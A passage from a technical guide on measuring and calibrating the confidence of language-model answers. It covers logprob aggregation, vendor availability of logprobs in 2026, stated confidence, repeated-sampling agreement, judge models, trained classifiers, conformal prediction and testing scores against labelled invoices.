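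Dong suggests two ways to use these numbers. One is to accept a label only above a minimum probability, such as 90% (see "Setting the threshold"). The other is to send an input to a person if the top two logprobs are close together. A difference between logprobs is the logarithm of a ratio, so the gap of 4.80 between "Neutral" and "Positive" means that "Neutral" was about 122 times as likely. A gap of 0.69 would mean twice as likely. Renormalising doesn't change the gap, so the gap is easier to compute correctly than the probability, but it ignores everything below second place. For example, a label with a probability of 0.45 is nine times as likely as a runner-up with 0.05, but the model would still write something else more than half the time.

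Neither figure shows whether "Neutral" is the right label. Plenty of readers would call the sentence mildly negative, and 0.979 is not the share of readers who would agree with the model. The label's probability is a softmax value like those from an image classifier, so the calibration and base-rate problems from the first section apply equally.

### Answers of several tokens

For a longer answer, the integrator has to combine several logprobs into one figure. Adding them up and raising $e$ to the sum gives the product of the probabilities. This is exactly the probability that the model writes the whole sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ in response to the prompt $x$:

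$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Unlike the confidences of scanned words in the previous section, token probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that errors are independent, because each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account.

The product has two common competitors. The geometric mean is $e$ raised to the average logprob, and the minimum is the probability of the least likely token. They can differ a great deal:

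| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens at 0.98, 0.60 and 0.99 | 0.582 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| The same three, plus six tokens of punctuation and field names at 1.00 | 0.582 | 0.942 | 0.60 |
| Forty tokens at 0.98 | 0.446 | 0.980 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.80, a developer would accept the first answer using the geometric mean of its token probabilities but reject it using either of the other two measures. The forty-token answer would fail only on the product of its token probabilities, even though each of those probabilities is high.

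The product of the token probabilities suits short answers that must be right in every token, such as an invoice total. It's a poor guide to longer answers, because it falls as the answer gets longer and because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model writes "3 May", "May 3" and "on 3 May" with a probability of 0.30 each, it gives the same date 90% of the time, but the product for each version is only 0.30.

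The geometric mean removes the effect of length, and OpenAI mentions averaging logprobs as a common way to choose the best of several outputs. But averaging can hide a single doubtful token. If the due date in a forty-token reply has a probability of 0.50 and every other token has 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.97. The minimum is 0.50, which exposes the doubtful date, but using the minimum also flags harmless choices of wording, like the "New" at 67%, and a long reply has many of those. For most extraction tasks, it is better to combine only the tokens of the field that matters.

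Dong also averages logprobs over each whole answer to estimate how well the retrieved documents support it. The average was highest when the search had found good material and lower when it had found poor material or none. This is weak evidence because the test covered three scenarios with a made-up knowledge base. There is also reason to expect failures, because text copied from a document is easy to predict whether or not the document is right. Together AI advises against using logprobs for open-ended generation. It also warns that logprobs are noisier deep in a long response, and that 0.7 from one model isn't equivalent to 0.7 from another.

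### Missing alternatives

A vendor that returns at most 20 alternatives leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. If one of the integrator's labels is missing from the list, its probability is unknown but not zero. It can't exceed the probability of the least likely token on the list, or one minus the sum of the listed probabilities.

If Dong's example had asked for only two alternatives, the response would give "Neutral" 0.979 and "Positive" 0.008, and "Negative" could have any probability from 0 to 0.008. The renormalised share of "Neutral" would then lie between 0.984 and 0.992. This range is narrow enough to ignore, but with many labels and probability spread more evenly among them, it can include the threshold. Treating missing labels as zero always gives the highest figure in the range, so any error overstates the confidence.

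The token that the service picked may not be on the list, because services usually pick at random according to the probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI masks the probabilities of such tokens. OpenAI's API has used −9999 in their place. An integrator who averages logprobs without checking for this value will get a confidence near zero for the whole answer.

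### Forced output formats

Many integrators make the model answer in a fixed format, such as one label from a list or a JSON object with certain fields. Services commonly enforce the format by removing every token that would break it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, before picking a token. If a vendor calculates logprobs after this step, they reflect the rescaled probabilities. For example, a model might give "Neutral" 0.50, "Mixed" 0.40, "Positive" 0.06 and "Negative" 0.04. If the list of allowed labels leaves out "Mixed", "Neutral" rises to 0.83 because the probability of "Mixed" is redistributed among the other labels. The same thing happens with the photograph of a sandwich in the first section.

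If the vendor calculates logprobs before this step, the 0.50 stays unchanged. Developers often can't tell whether the logprobs they receive were calculated before or after it. Dong's example restricts the answer to the three labels, but their probabilities add up to only 0.99. The vendor may have calculated them before the restriction, but the missing 1% could also belong to permitted fragments such as "Neut". A quick test is to give the model a list of labels that obviously lacks the right one and check whether the returned probabilities still add up to one.

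A fixed format also adds tokens that carry no information. When the format requires a quotation mark or a field name, its probability is at or near one, which is how the six extra tokens in the table above raised the geometric mean from 0.835 to 0.942. The position of the token that determines the label can also change. Together AI's sample code sorts emails into "work", "personal", "spam" and "other", and reads only the first token. The same code would fail for the labels "not spam" and "not sure". Both begin with "not", so the first token would have a high probability even if the model gave the two labels equal probability.

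### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write a long working-out, which the vendor usually hides or summarises, before they give an answer. The answer's logprob then depends on the reasoning as well as on the question. If $a$ is the answer, $x$ the question and $r$ one possible course of reasoning, the probability that the model ends up with $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

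When a model reasons before answering, a single response can only include the probability of the answer given the reasoning that the model happened to produce. This leaves out the uncertainty about which conclusion the reasoning would reach. Suppose a model's reasoning concludes that a comment is "toxic" in 70% of attempts and "not toxic" in 30%, and the model then writes either conclusion with a probability of 0.99. Every response will come with a confidence of 0.99, even though the model calls the comment toxic only about 70% of the time.

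The same thing happens without a special reasoning mode if the prompt asks for an explanation first and a label second. Putting the label first restores the information in its logprob, but the model then answers without working anything out, which can make the answer worse. An integrator can combine the answer from a run with reasoning and the logprob from a run without it only if tests show that the logprob predicts errors in the reasoned answer, because the two runs are different procedures and may disagree.

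### Who returns logprobs in December 2026

| Models | Logprobs in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" | OpenAI's guide |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's guide |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Very probably not | A software directory, read together with OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 |
| Google's Gemini 3 series | No | A reply on Google's developer forum |
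| Google's Gemini 4 | Unclear | The forum reply covers only "3.X models" |
| Anthropic's Claude models | No | The API has no field for them |
| xAI's Grok models | The API has fields for them, but support may vary by model | Client libraries |
| Open-weight models on Together AI | Yes | Together AI's documentation |

OpenAI gives the clearest rule in *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove the logprob parameters from their requests whenever reasoning effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6.1 Terra accepts "none" but defaults to "medium", so a developer who wants logprobs has to switch reasoning off explicitly. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept "none", and OpenAI advises developers to use "low" instead. Developers who upgrade from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol therefore lose the option of getting logprobs.

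GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, the API rejects requests that set the model's reasoning effort to "none". If OpenAI still limits logprobs to that setting, as it did for GPT-6, this model doesn't return them either.

The restriction is older than GPT-6. Customers on OpenAI's forum report that no reasoning model has had logprobs since o1-preview, the company's first. One team used logprobs to measure confidence in answers drawn from retrieved documents, and had to remove them when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's newer developer interface, the Responses API, also started without logprobs. In the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a customer who wanted to try the API reported that they needed logprobs but found no parameter for them. Another customer later posted a working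 request to GPT-4.1 nano with 20 alternatives. A missing feature can therefore return, though the customers in these threads had no date to plan around.

Google's support for logprobs has been less consistent. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, customers report errors when requesting logprobs from several earlier Gemini models, and one reports reaching a daily limit on such requests after three calls. In July 2025, Dong's tutorial, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, officially announced the feature for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses.

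Customers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* report that on 24 October 2025 the same model stopped returning logprobs through the Gemini API, Google's simpler route to its models. Code that had worked the day before produced an error, and nobody in the thread had found an announcement. One customer got logprobs back by switching to Vertex AI. But a customer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that in 2026 two preview models on Vertex AI, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, began rejecting requests for logprobs from one day to the next.

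Another customer in that thread adds that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning logprobs too. In a later post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reports that they still work perfectly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the stoppage was either temporary or limited to some customers. J_Kvt also asks Google whether the absence of logprobs from newer models is a bug or a decision. The reply was that the service is working as intended and that logprobs are "no longer returned for 3.X models". It didn't address whether later models would have them, so an integrator considering Gemini 4 should send a test request before designing anything around its logprobs.

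Anthropic's developer interface, the Messages API, has never had a field for logprobs. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list dozens of changes between late September and 9 November, none involving logprobs. Two models in those notes, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, always reason before answering, so logprobs for their answers would have the problem described above.

The evidence on whether xAI returns log probabilities comes from third-party software. A copy of xAI's request format on docs.rs, a site for programming documentation, has fields for logprobs and for the number of alternatives. It marks a neighbouring parameter as unsupported by reasoning models, but not these two. Pydantic's library for connecting to many vendors' models has settings for both. Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* includes a response with an empty logprobs field, but the request didn't ask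 for logprobs, so the example doesn't show whether the models can return them.

DeepSeek has offered logprobs through its own API. DeepSeek and Mistral publish weights for many of their models, which matters more to an integrator who depends on logprobs. Whoever runs a model has its probabilities at every step. An integrator can therefore run the model on its own machines or rent it from a host that returns the probabilities, and no vendor can then withdraw them. Together AI's examples use a small Qwen model with reasoning switched off. An integrator who takes this route gives up some capability and has to test the smaller model's answers as well as its confidence.

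### How the field goes missing

An integrator's code has to handle logprobs that don't arrive, and customers report several ways this can happen. The most helpful is an error that names the cause, such as "Logprobs is not supported for this model" from Google's service or "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" from OpenAI's. An error can also depend on which interface the developer uses. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a customer reports that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface rejected "logprobs" as an unknown name.

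The failure can also look like an outage. A customer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that requests to GPT-5.2 had worked until a few days earlier, then began to fail with a general server error. The error message suggested trying again, which would not help if the cause was permanent. Another customer tested four models and found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 failed when a request specified two or more alternatives per token, while GPT-5.1 worked with up to five. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 accepted 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

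A request can also succeed but return no logprobs. The Responses API has one parameter that requests logprobs and another that sets the number of alternative tokens. In the same customer's tests, all four models answered normally but returned no logprobs when the request set only the number of alternatives. An earlier post in the thread describes getting a logprob for the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives.

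Finally, a response can include the logprobs field but leave it empty. The customer who started *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread about using logprobs as a confidence signal for labels, sent GPT-5.1 the same short greeting twice with reasoning off. The plain request returned nine logprobs, but the one that required a fixed JSON format returned none. GPT-5.2 did the same, although the older GPT-4.1 returned logprobs with the same kind of format. This is only one customer's test, but developers would want logprobs and a fixed JSON format together for classification.

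An empty list of logprobs is the most dangerous of these failures because it can make code accept every answer. The sum of an empty list is 0, and $e^0 = 1$, so code that calculates the product of the token probabilities will report 100% confidence. If the code calculates an average instead, the result may be "not a number", depending on the programming library. Most languages treat any comparison with that value as false, so a rule such as "send to a person if confidence is below 0.85" won't apply, and the answer goes through.

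The remedy is to check that the list has as many entries as expected before doing any arithmetic, and to treat a missing value as a reason for review. This check matters even more for developers who reach a model through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several vendors, because a gateway can drop a parameter that the vendor would have accepted.

### Why vendors withhold logprobs

Vendors have given few reasons for not returning logprobs. The most specific came in a forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, where LossFunctionary asked why the Interactions API, Google's newer interface to Gemini, had no logprob settings. The reply was that Google had streamlined the interface by removing candidates, the alternative outputs in the older one, so that developers get the "single best answer". This explains why the alternatives are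 gone but not why logprobs are missing, since a service could still return a single answer with its own logprob.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the availability of logprobs depends on whether a model is reasoning. One plausible reason is that the logprobs would mislead customers, since an answer that follows hidden reasoning tends to get high probabilities. OpenAI may also want to keep the reasoning secret, and a list of logprobs normally includes the tokens themselves, so logprobs for the reasoning would reveal its text. A vendor could still return logprobs for the final answer alone, with a warning that they can mislead.

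Vendors probably limit access to logprobs partly to protect their models from copying. A competitor can train a model on a better model's answers, and logprobs make each answer more useful for training. When Gemini answers "Neutral", for example, the logprobs also show how likely the other labels were. A vendor that returns 20 alternatives provides this information for every token of every reply. Outsiders can also use logprobs to work out some details of how a model is built.

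No vendor quoted here says it withholds logprobs to prevent copying, so the case for that explanation rests on how well it fits what vendors do. Logprobs are easiest to get for models from companies that publish their weights, and those companies have nothing to protect from this kind of copying. OpenAI withholds logprobs for its most capable models but permits them for cheaper ones, although the reasoning rule alone would produce the same pattern. Anthropic has a category of refusals called "reasoning_extraction", which suggests that it guards its models' reasoning against outsiders, but this isn't evidence about logprobs.

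Maintenance may be another reason. A customer on OpenAI's forum guesses that the company calculates logprobs separately so that it can hide the special tokens that control the model. If that is right, OpenAI has to maintain the calculation for each new model, which would fit the server errors that began and ended without notice.

Vendors are willing to return some kinds of confidence score. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced a service that runs on GPT-6 Luna and handles questions with a limited set of answers. *Release* (Willison, 2026) shows the service's response to a yes-or-no question about a photograph, which includes a "probability" field. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists similar products from four other companies. One probability per question is much less useful for copying a model than 20 alternatives for every token,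 and it is all that many integrators wanted from logprobs.

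## Estimating confidence when the vendor returns no score

When a model returns no logprobs, a developer can estimate confidence by asking the model for a score, repeating the question and counting how many answers agree, having a second model check the answer, or training a small classifier on earlier answers that people have labelled right or wrong. These methods need only the text of the answers, so they work with every vendor. All but the classifier will produce a score on the first day, but the developer needs such labels to find out how often answers with a given score are correct.

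### Stated confidence

The cheapest method is to ask the model for its confidence in the prompt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer letter and a confidence score, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty and 25 as a random guess among four options. The table gives some of the results. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers (see "Testing a score against real outcomes"), so 0.10 is a gap of 10 percentage points.

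| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were about equally accurate, but 4.6 had half the calibration error. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, did far worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its confidence figures had little relation to whether its answers were right. A quarter of the questions ask for things a model has no way of finding out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, so an integrator who sorts comments or reads invoices shouldn't expect the same errors.

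*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The researchers compared these figures with the true chances from US life tables. For a guess within one year, the models stated 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%. For a guess within 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037 on this task, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. A developer who tests stated confidence only on easy inputs may conclude that the figures are too low and trust them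 on hard inputs, where they are too high.

Asking a model to state its confidence takes only about one ordinary call, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). The extra text matters more when the answer is a short label. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens when it stated its confidence as when it gave only the label, or 1.3 times as many with reasoning switched on.

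Sometimes a model's reply has no readable confidence figure. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, could read one from GPT-4.1 mini's replies to 39 of 50 science questions, but to only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems. The integrator's code should treat a missing figure as a reason for review, as with missing logprobs.

### Why stated figures are high and round

A model states its confidence as text, and language models write some numbers far more often than others. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight different confidence values and gave 95% for more than half of the reviews. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the chat models' figures and 61.1% of the reasoning models' were multiples of five. They attribute this to the models imitating people, who also round their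 confidence.

Vendors refine their models with reward models, which score answers roughly as human raters would. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, so this training pushes confidence figures up and can spoil a model's earlier calibration.

Training a model specifically to state better figures helps less than one might expect. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open-weight models stated less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their answers, and that wrong answers also came with high figures. They then trained one of the models with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In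 their analysis, the push that such training gives to a confidence value $c_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i \,(u_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states $c_i$, $\eta_i$ is that value's logit, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it and $J$ is the average reward over all values. If the model states "40%" once in a hundred answers, the factor $\pi_i$ is 0.01, so the training hardly moves that value even when it would be the right one. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

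Bunched scores leave an integrator few thresholds to choose from. With the film reviews, one threshold sent 23.6% of the labels to a person and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold sent 39.7% to a person and left the rest 98.7% accurate.

Asking the model to state its confidence in words instead of a number can help. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model marked uncertain cases as certain 80% of the time on a numerical scale, but only 14% of the time in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found better calibration with labelled bands, such as "almost certain", than with a number alone. But a short list of bands gives developers no more thresholds to choose from than Qwen3-32B's eight values did.

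### "I don't know" as a signal

An integrator can also tell the model that it may decline to answer, and send the declined questions to a person. How many errors this catches depends heavily on the model. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions that penalises guessing. The firm reports how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put this rate at 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

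Suppose both models answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At these rates, GPT-5.6 Sol gives 368 wrong answers and declines 32 questions, while GPT-6 Astra gives 204 wrong answers and declines 196. The integrator then receives answers that are right 62% of the time from GPT-5.6 Sol and 75% of the time from GPT-6 Astra. The upgrade also sends about six times as many declined questions to a person.

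A model can also get a low guessing rate by declining nearly every question, including ones it would have answered correctly. When GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's overall ranking for this test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%.

### Agreement among repeated answers

An integrator can send the same input several times, say in ten calls instead of one, and use the share of responses that give the most common answer as the confidence score. With a reasoning model, this also captures the uncertainty in the hidden reasoning, which the answer's logprob leaves out.

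They still give only a rough figure. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ answers agree, the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a share, runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 answers in 10, the interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. The model might give this answer about half the time or nearly always. Even 10 in 10 is compatible with a true share of 0.72. Asking 50 times and getting 40 matching answers narrows the interval to between 0.67 and 0.89, at five times the cost.

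The interval describes how often the model gives an answer, and more calls won't show whether that answer is right. Suppose a reader's comment quotes an insult to criticise it, and the model labels the comment toxic every time. As the number of calls grows, the interval will narrow towards 100% for the wrong label. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that agreement can be high and wrong only if the votes concentrate on one wrong answer. If errors always split evenly between two or more wrong answers, none of them could get more than half the votes. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so no level of agreement rules out an error.

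On hard questions, models often give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected by asking models each question 50 times. On four-option graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For 28% of the questions, every student who asked got a wrong majority answer with high agreement, though Ding suspects that a few answer keys are faulty. In a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, the majority answer was wrong in 36% of the cases with high agreement.

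As models improve, checking whether repeated samples agree may catch a smaller share of their errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. In two families of open-weight models, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector based on agreement had an AUC of 0.88 for the varying errors and 0.46 for the repeated ones, slightly worse than guessing.

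On simpler classification tasks, Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the methods directly, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Method | Calibration error | Cost relative to a bare label |
|---|---|---|
| Random figures | 0.225 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.184 | 1.9 |
| Two best guesses, each with a stated figure | 0.131 | 2.6 |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.266 | 4.0 |
| Average stated confidence over four answers | 0.187 | 7.4 |

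Confidence scores based on agreement among four answers were worse calibrated than random scores, partly because a model that always repeats itself scores 100% even when it is wrong. Agreement still ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than chance. Asking the model for two guesses cost less and worked better.

Weighting votes by confidence doesn't fix the method either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tried seven weightings with eight models and five sets of questions, and none gave a statistically significant improvement on a plain majority vote. Agreement is more useful for saving money. Ding calculated that stopping as soon as a consensus forms would need 60% fewer calls than always asking 50 times, with the same error rate. A split vote is also a good reason to involve a person, but a unanimous answer may still need review.

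### Vendors that fix the temperature

Repeated answers vary more at a higher temperature, a setting that the service divides the logits by before applying softmax. If a model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.80 and "not toxic" 0.20 at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. A developer who estimates confidence from the share of repeated answers that match could therefore get about 94%, 80% or 67% from the same model, depending on the temperature.

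Some vendors no longer let developers set the temperature. Google Cloud announced on 21 July in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for temperature, top-K and top-P (the last two limit which tokens the model can pick from). A request that sets these values still succeeds. The default temperature for 3.5 Flash-Lite is 1.0, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* page. Similarly, Michael and colleagues could run OpenAI's o3 only at a temperature of 1.0.

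Suppose a publisher accepts a label when at least 9 of 10 answers agree, and tuned this rule at a temperature of 0.5. For a comment with the probabilities above, "toxic" would pass 89% of the time. If the publisher moves to a model with the same probabilities but a fixed temperature of 1, "toxic" would pass 38% of the time. The review queue would grow without any error message.

Developers can still test a model's confidence by varying the input. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of the questions. Part of the model's apparent confidence had come from the positions of the options. Repeating an identical prompt would not have revealed this.

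### A second model as judge

The integrator can send the question and the answer to another model and ask whether the answer is correct, which usually adds one call. The judge can be a model that returns logprobs, or a service such as OpenAI's Decisions API that returns a probability. Otherwise the integrator has to ask the judge for a stated confidence, which has the problems described above. Michael and colleagues tested this by having models rate 2,000 prepared answers, half of them deliberately false. On average the models were overconfident in these answers.

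A judge's value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first model. Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge approves 95% of the right answers. If the judge also approves 20 of the wrong answers, 2.3% of the approved answers are wrong. If it shares the misconception behind half of the errors and approves 50 wrong answers, 5.5% of the approved answers are wrong.

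The evidence on shared mistakes is mixed. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same error every time, and found that Llama 3.1 70B did so too on only 9.6% of them. Ding found much more overlap. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a science question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. The two measures aren't comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models had got wrong, and a four-option question has only three wrong answers. Both results are compatible with a judge that catches many errors but persistently misses some. Adding more judges may not help with the errors it misses, since all four models Ding compared got the same 6 of 46 questions wrong.

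Tan and colleagues got the best results from a checking model that was larger than the first model and came from a different family. They read the checking model's internal state instead of asking it for a verdict, and an integrator can read that state only if the model has open weights. Choosing a model from a different family is still a sensible starting point for an ordinary judge, which is asked for a verdict.

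### A classifier trained on the integrator's own outcomes

A developer who has collected answers marked right or wrong can train a classifier to predict whether the next answer will be right. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) split such a collection in two. For each new question, their method finds the 20 most similar questions in one part and looks up how often the model answered them correctly. A simple classifier trained on the other part combines that success rate with the model's stated confidence and, if available, measures of agreement among repeated answers.

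The table compares calibration errors for GPT-4.1 on four sets of questions. "Rescaled" means the stated confidence after temperature scaling, which requires fitting a single number to the labelled outcomes.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Rescaled | Classifier, one answer | Classifier, 21 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.088 | 0.040 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
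| CommonSense QA | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

Most of the improvement comes from having labelled outcomes at all. On three of the four sets, rescaling the stated confidence did as well as the classifier or slightly better. Rescaling can't change the order of the answers, however, so it can't match the classifier's gains in ranking. On SimpleQA, the classifier raised the AUC from 0.632 to 0.782, though only to 0.667 when it had a single answer to work with.

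The classifier costs almost nothing to run. Most of the money goes on labels and, if the integrator wants the better ranking, on 20 extra answers. The researchers used between 4,326 and 10,000 questions per set. The method also needs past questions that resemble the new ones. A publisher whose labelled comments are all about football will get little help with comments about an election.

### Conformal prediction without logprobs

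Conformal prediction uses labelled outcomes to produce a set of possible answers rather than a confidence figure. The set contains the right answer with a probability the integrator chooses. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for models that return no logits. On question answering, this version mostly outperformed versions that use logits.

A simple version needs only repeated answers. Suppose a publisher labels 99 comments as toxic or not and asks the model about each one ten times. Each comment's score is the share of votes that did not go to the correct label. To be right 90% of the time, the publisher sorts the $n = 99$ scores and takes the one at position

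$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate of 0.1. If the 90th score is 0.8, the set for a new comment includes every label that gets at least 2 of 10 votes. A vote of 9 to 1 produces a set with one label, which the publisher can act on. A vote of 7 to 3 produces a set with both, and the comment goes to a person.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with a probability of at least 90%, even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. The guarantee requires the new comment and the 99 labelled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

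The 90% is an average over all comments, including those for which the set contains both labels and so can't be wrong. If that happens for 40% of comments, all the errors fall among the other 60%, where up to 17% of the labels could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The method also doesn't detect errors that the model makes every time. If the correct label gets no votes for ten or more of the 99 comments, the 90th score is 1 and every set contains both labels, so the guarantee still holds but the publisher has to review every comment.

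The guarantee may no longer hold if the vendor changes the model, because the 99 scores came from the old one. If the new model votes unanimously on every comment and is wrong about 15% of them, the old cut-off will produce sets that each contain a single label, and 15% of them will be wrong, above the guaranteed maximum of 10%. The publisher's labels remain valid, so once it knows the model has changed, it can restore the guarantee by sending the 99 comments to the new model ten times each, for a total of 990 calls, and computing a new cut-off.

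## Testing a score against real outcomes

An integrator can also use the labels needed for a conformal guarantee to check whether a vendor's score is calibrated on the integrator's own inputs. Suppose a company pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month and uses a document service to read the total on each one. The service returns a confidence score with every total, and the company wants to pay high-scoring invoices without a clerk checking them. To learn how often a total with a given score is right, the company needs a sample of its own invoices for which it knows the correct totals.

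### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. Decide what counts as correct. The company pays the whole total, so one wrong digit makes it an error, however many other digits are right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends testing confidence at the level where the integrator uses it, which may be a token, a field, a table or a document.
2. Draw invoices at random from all recent traffic, including those the system accepted. Records of past corrections won't do, because clerks mostly see low-scoring invoices, and suppliers are more likely to report an underpayment than an overpayment.
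3. Label the invoices without showing anyone the scores or the service's readings. A clerk types the total from the image, and a program compares it with the service's answer. A clerk who sees "1,284.50, confidence 99%" first will tend to agree with it.
4. Sort the invoices into groups by score, and calculate the mean score and the share correct in each group.
5. Put an interval around each share, such as the Wilson interval from the previous section, to show how far chance could have moved it.

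Clerks make mistakes too. If the service is right 99% of the time and clerks mistype 2% of totals, the company will measure the service's accuracy as about 97%. A second clerk can correct most of the typing errors by checking only the totals where the first clerk and the service disagree, since a mistyped total will rarely equal a misread one.

Suppose the company labels 1,000 invoices and gets the reliability table below. To keep the arithmetic simple, all invoices in a group have the same score. With real scores, the first column would contain each group's mean score.

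| Score | Invoices | Correct | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 528 | 88% | 85% to 90% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 148 | 74% | 68% to 80% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 68 | 68% | 58% to 76% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 48 | 48% | 38% to 58% |

The service is overconfident. In the top three groups, the score is above the interval, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The result for the lowest group is consistent with a calibrated score, but also with one that is off by 10 points.

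### How many labels it takes

To know a rate $p$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, an integrator needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

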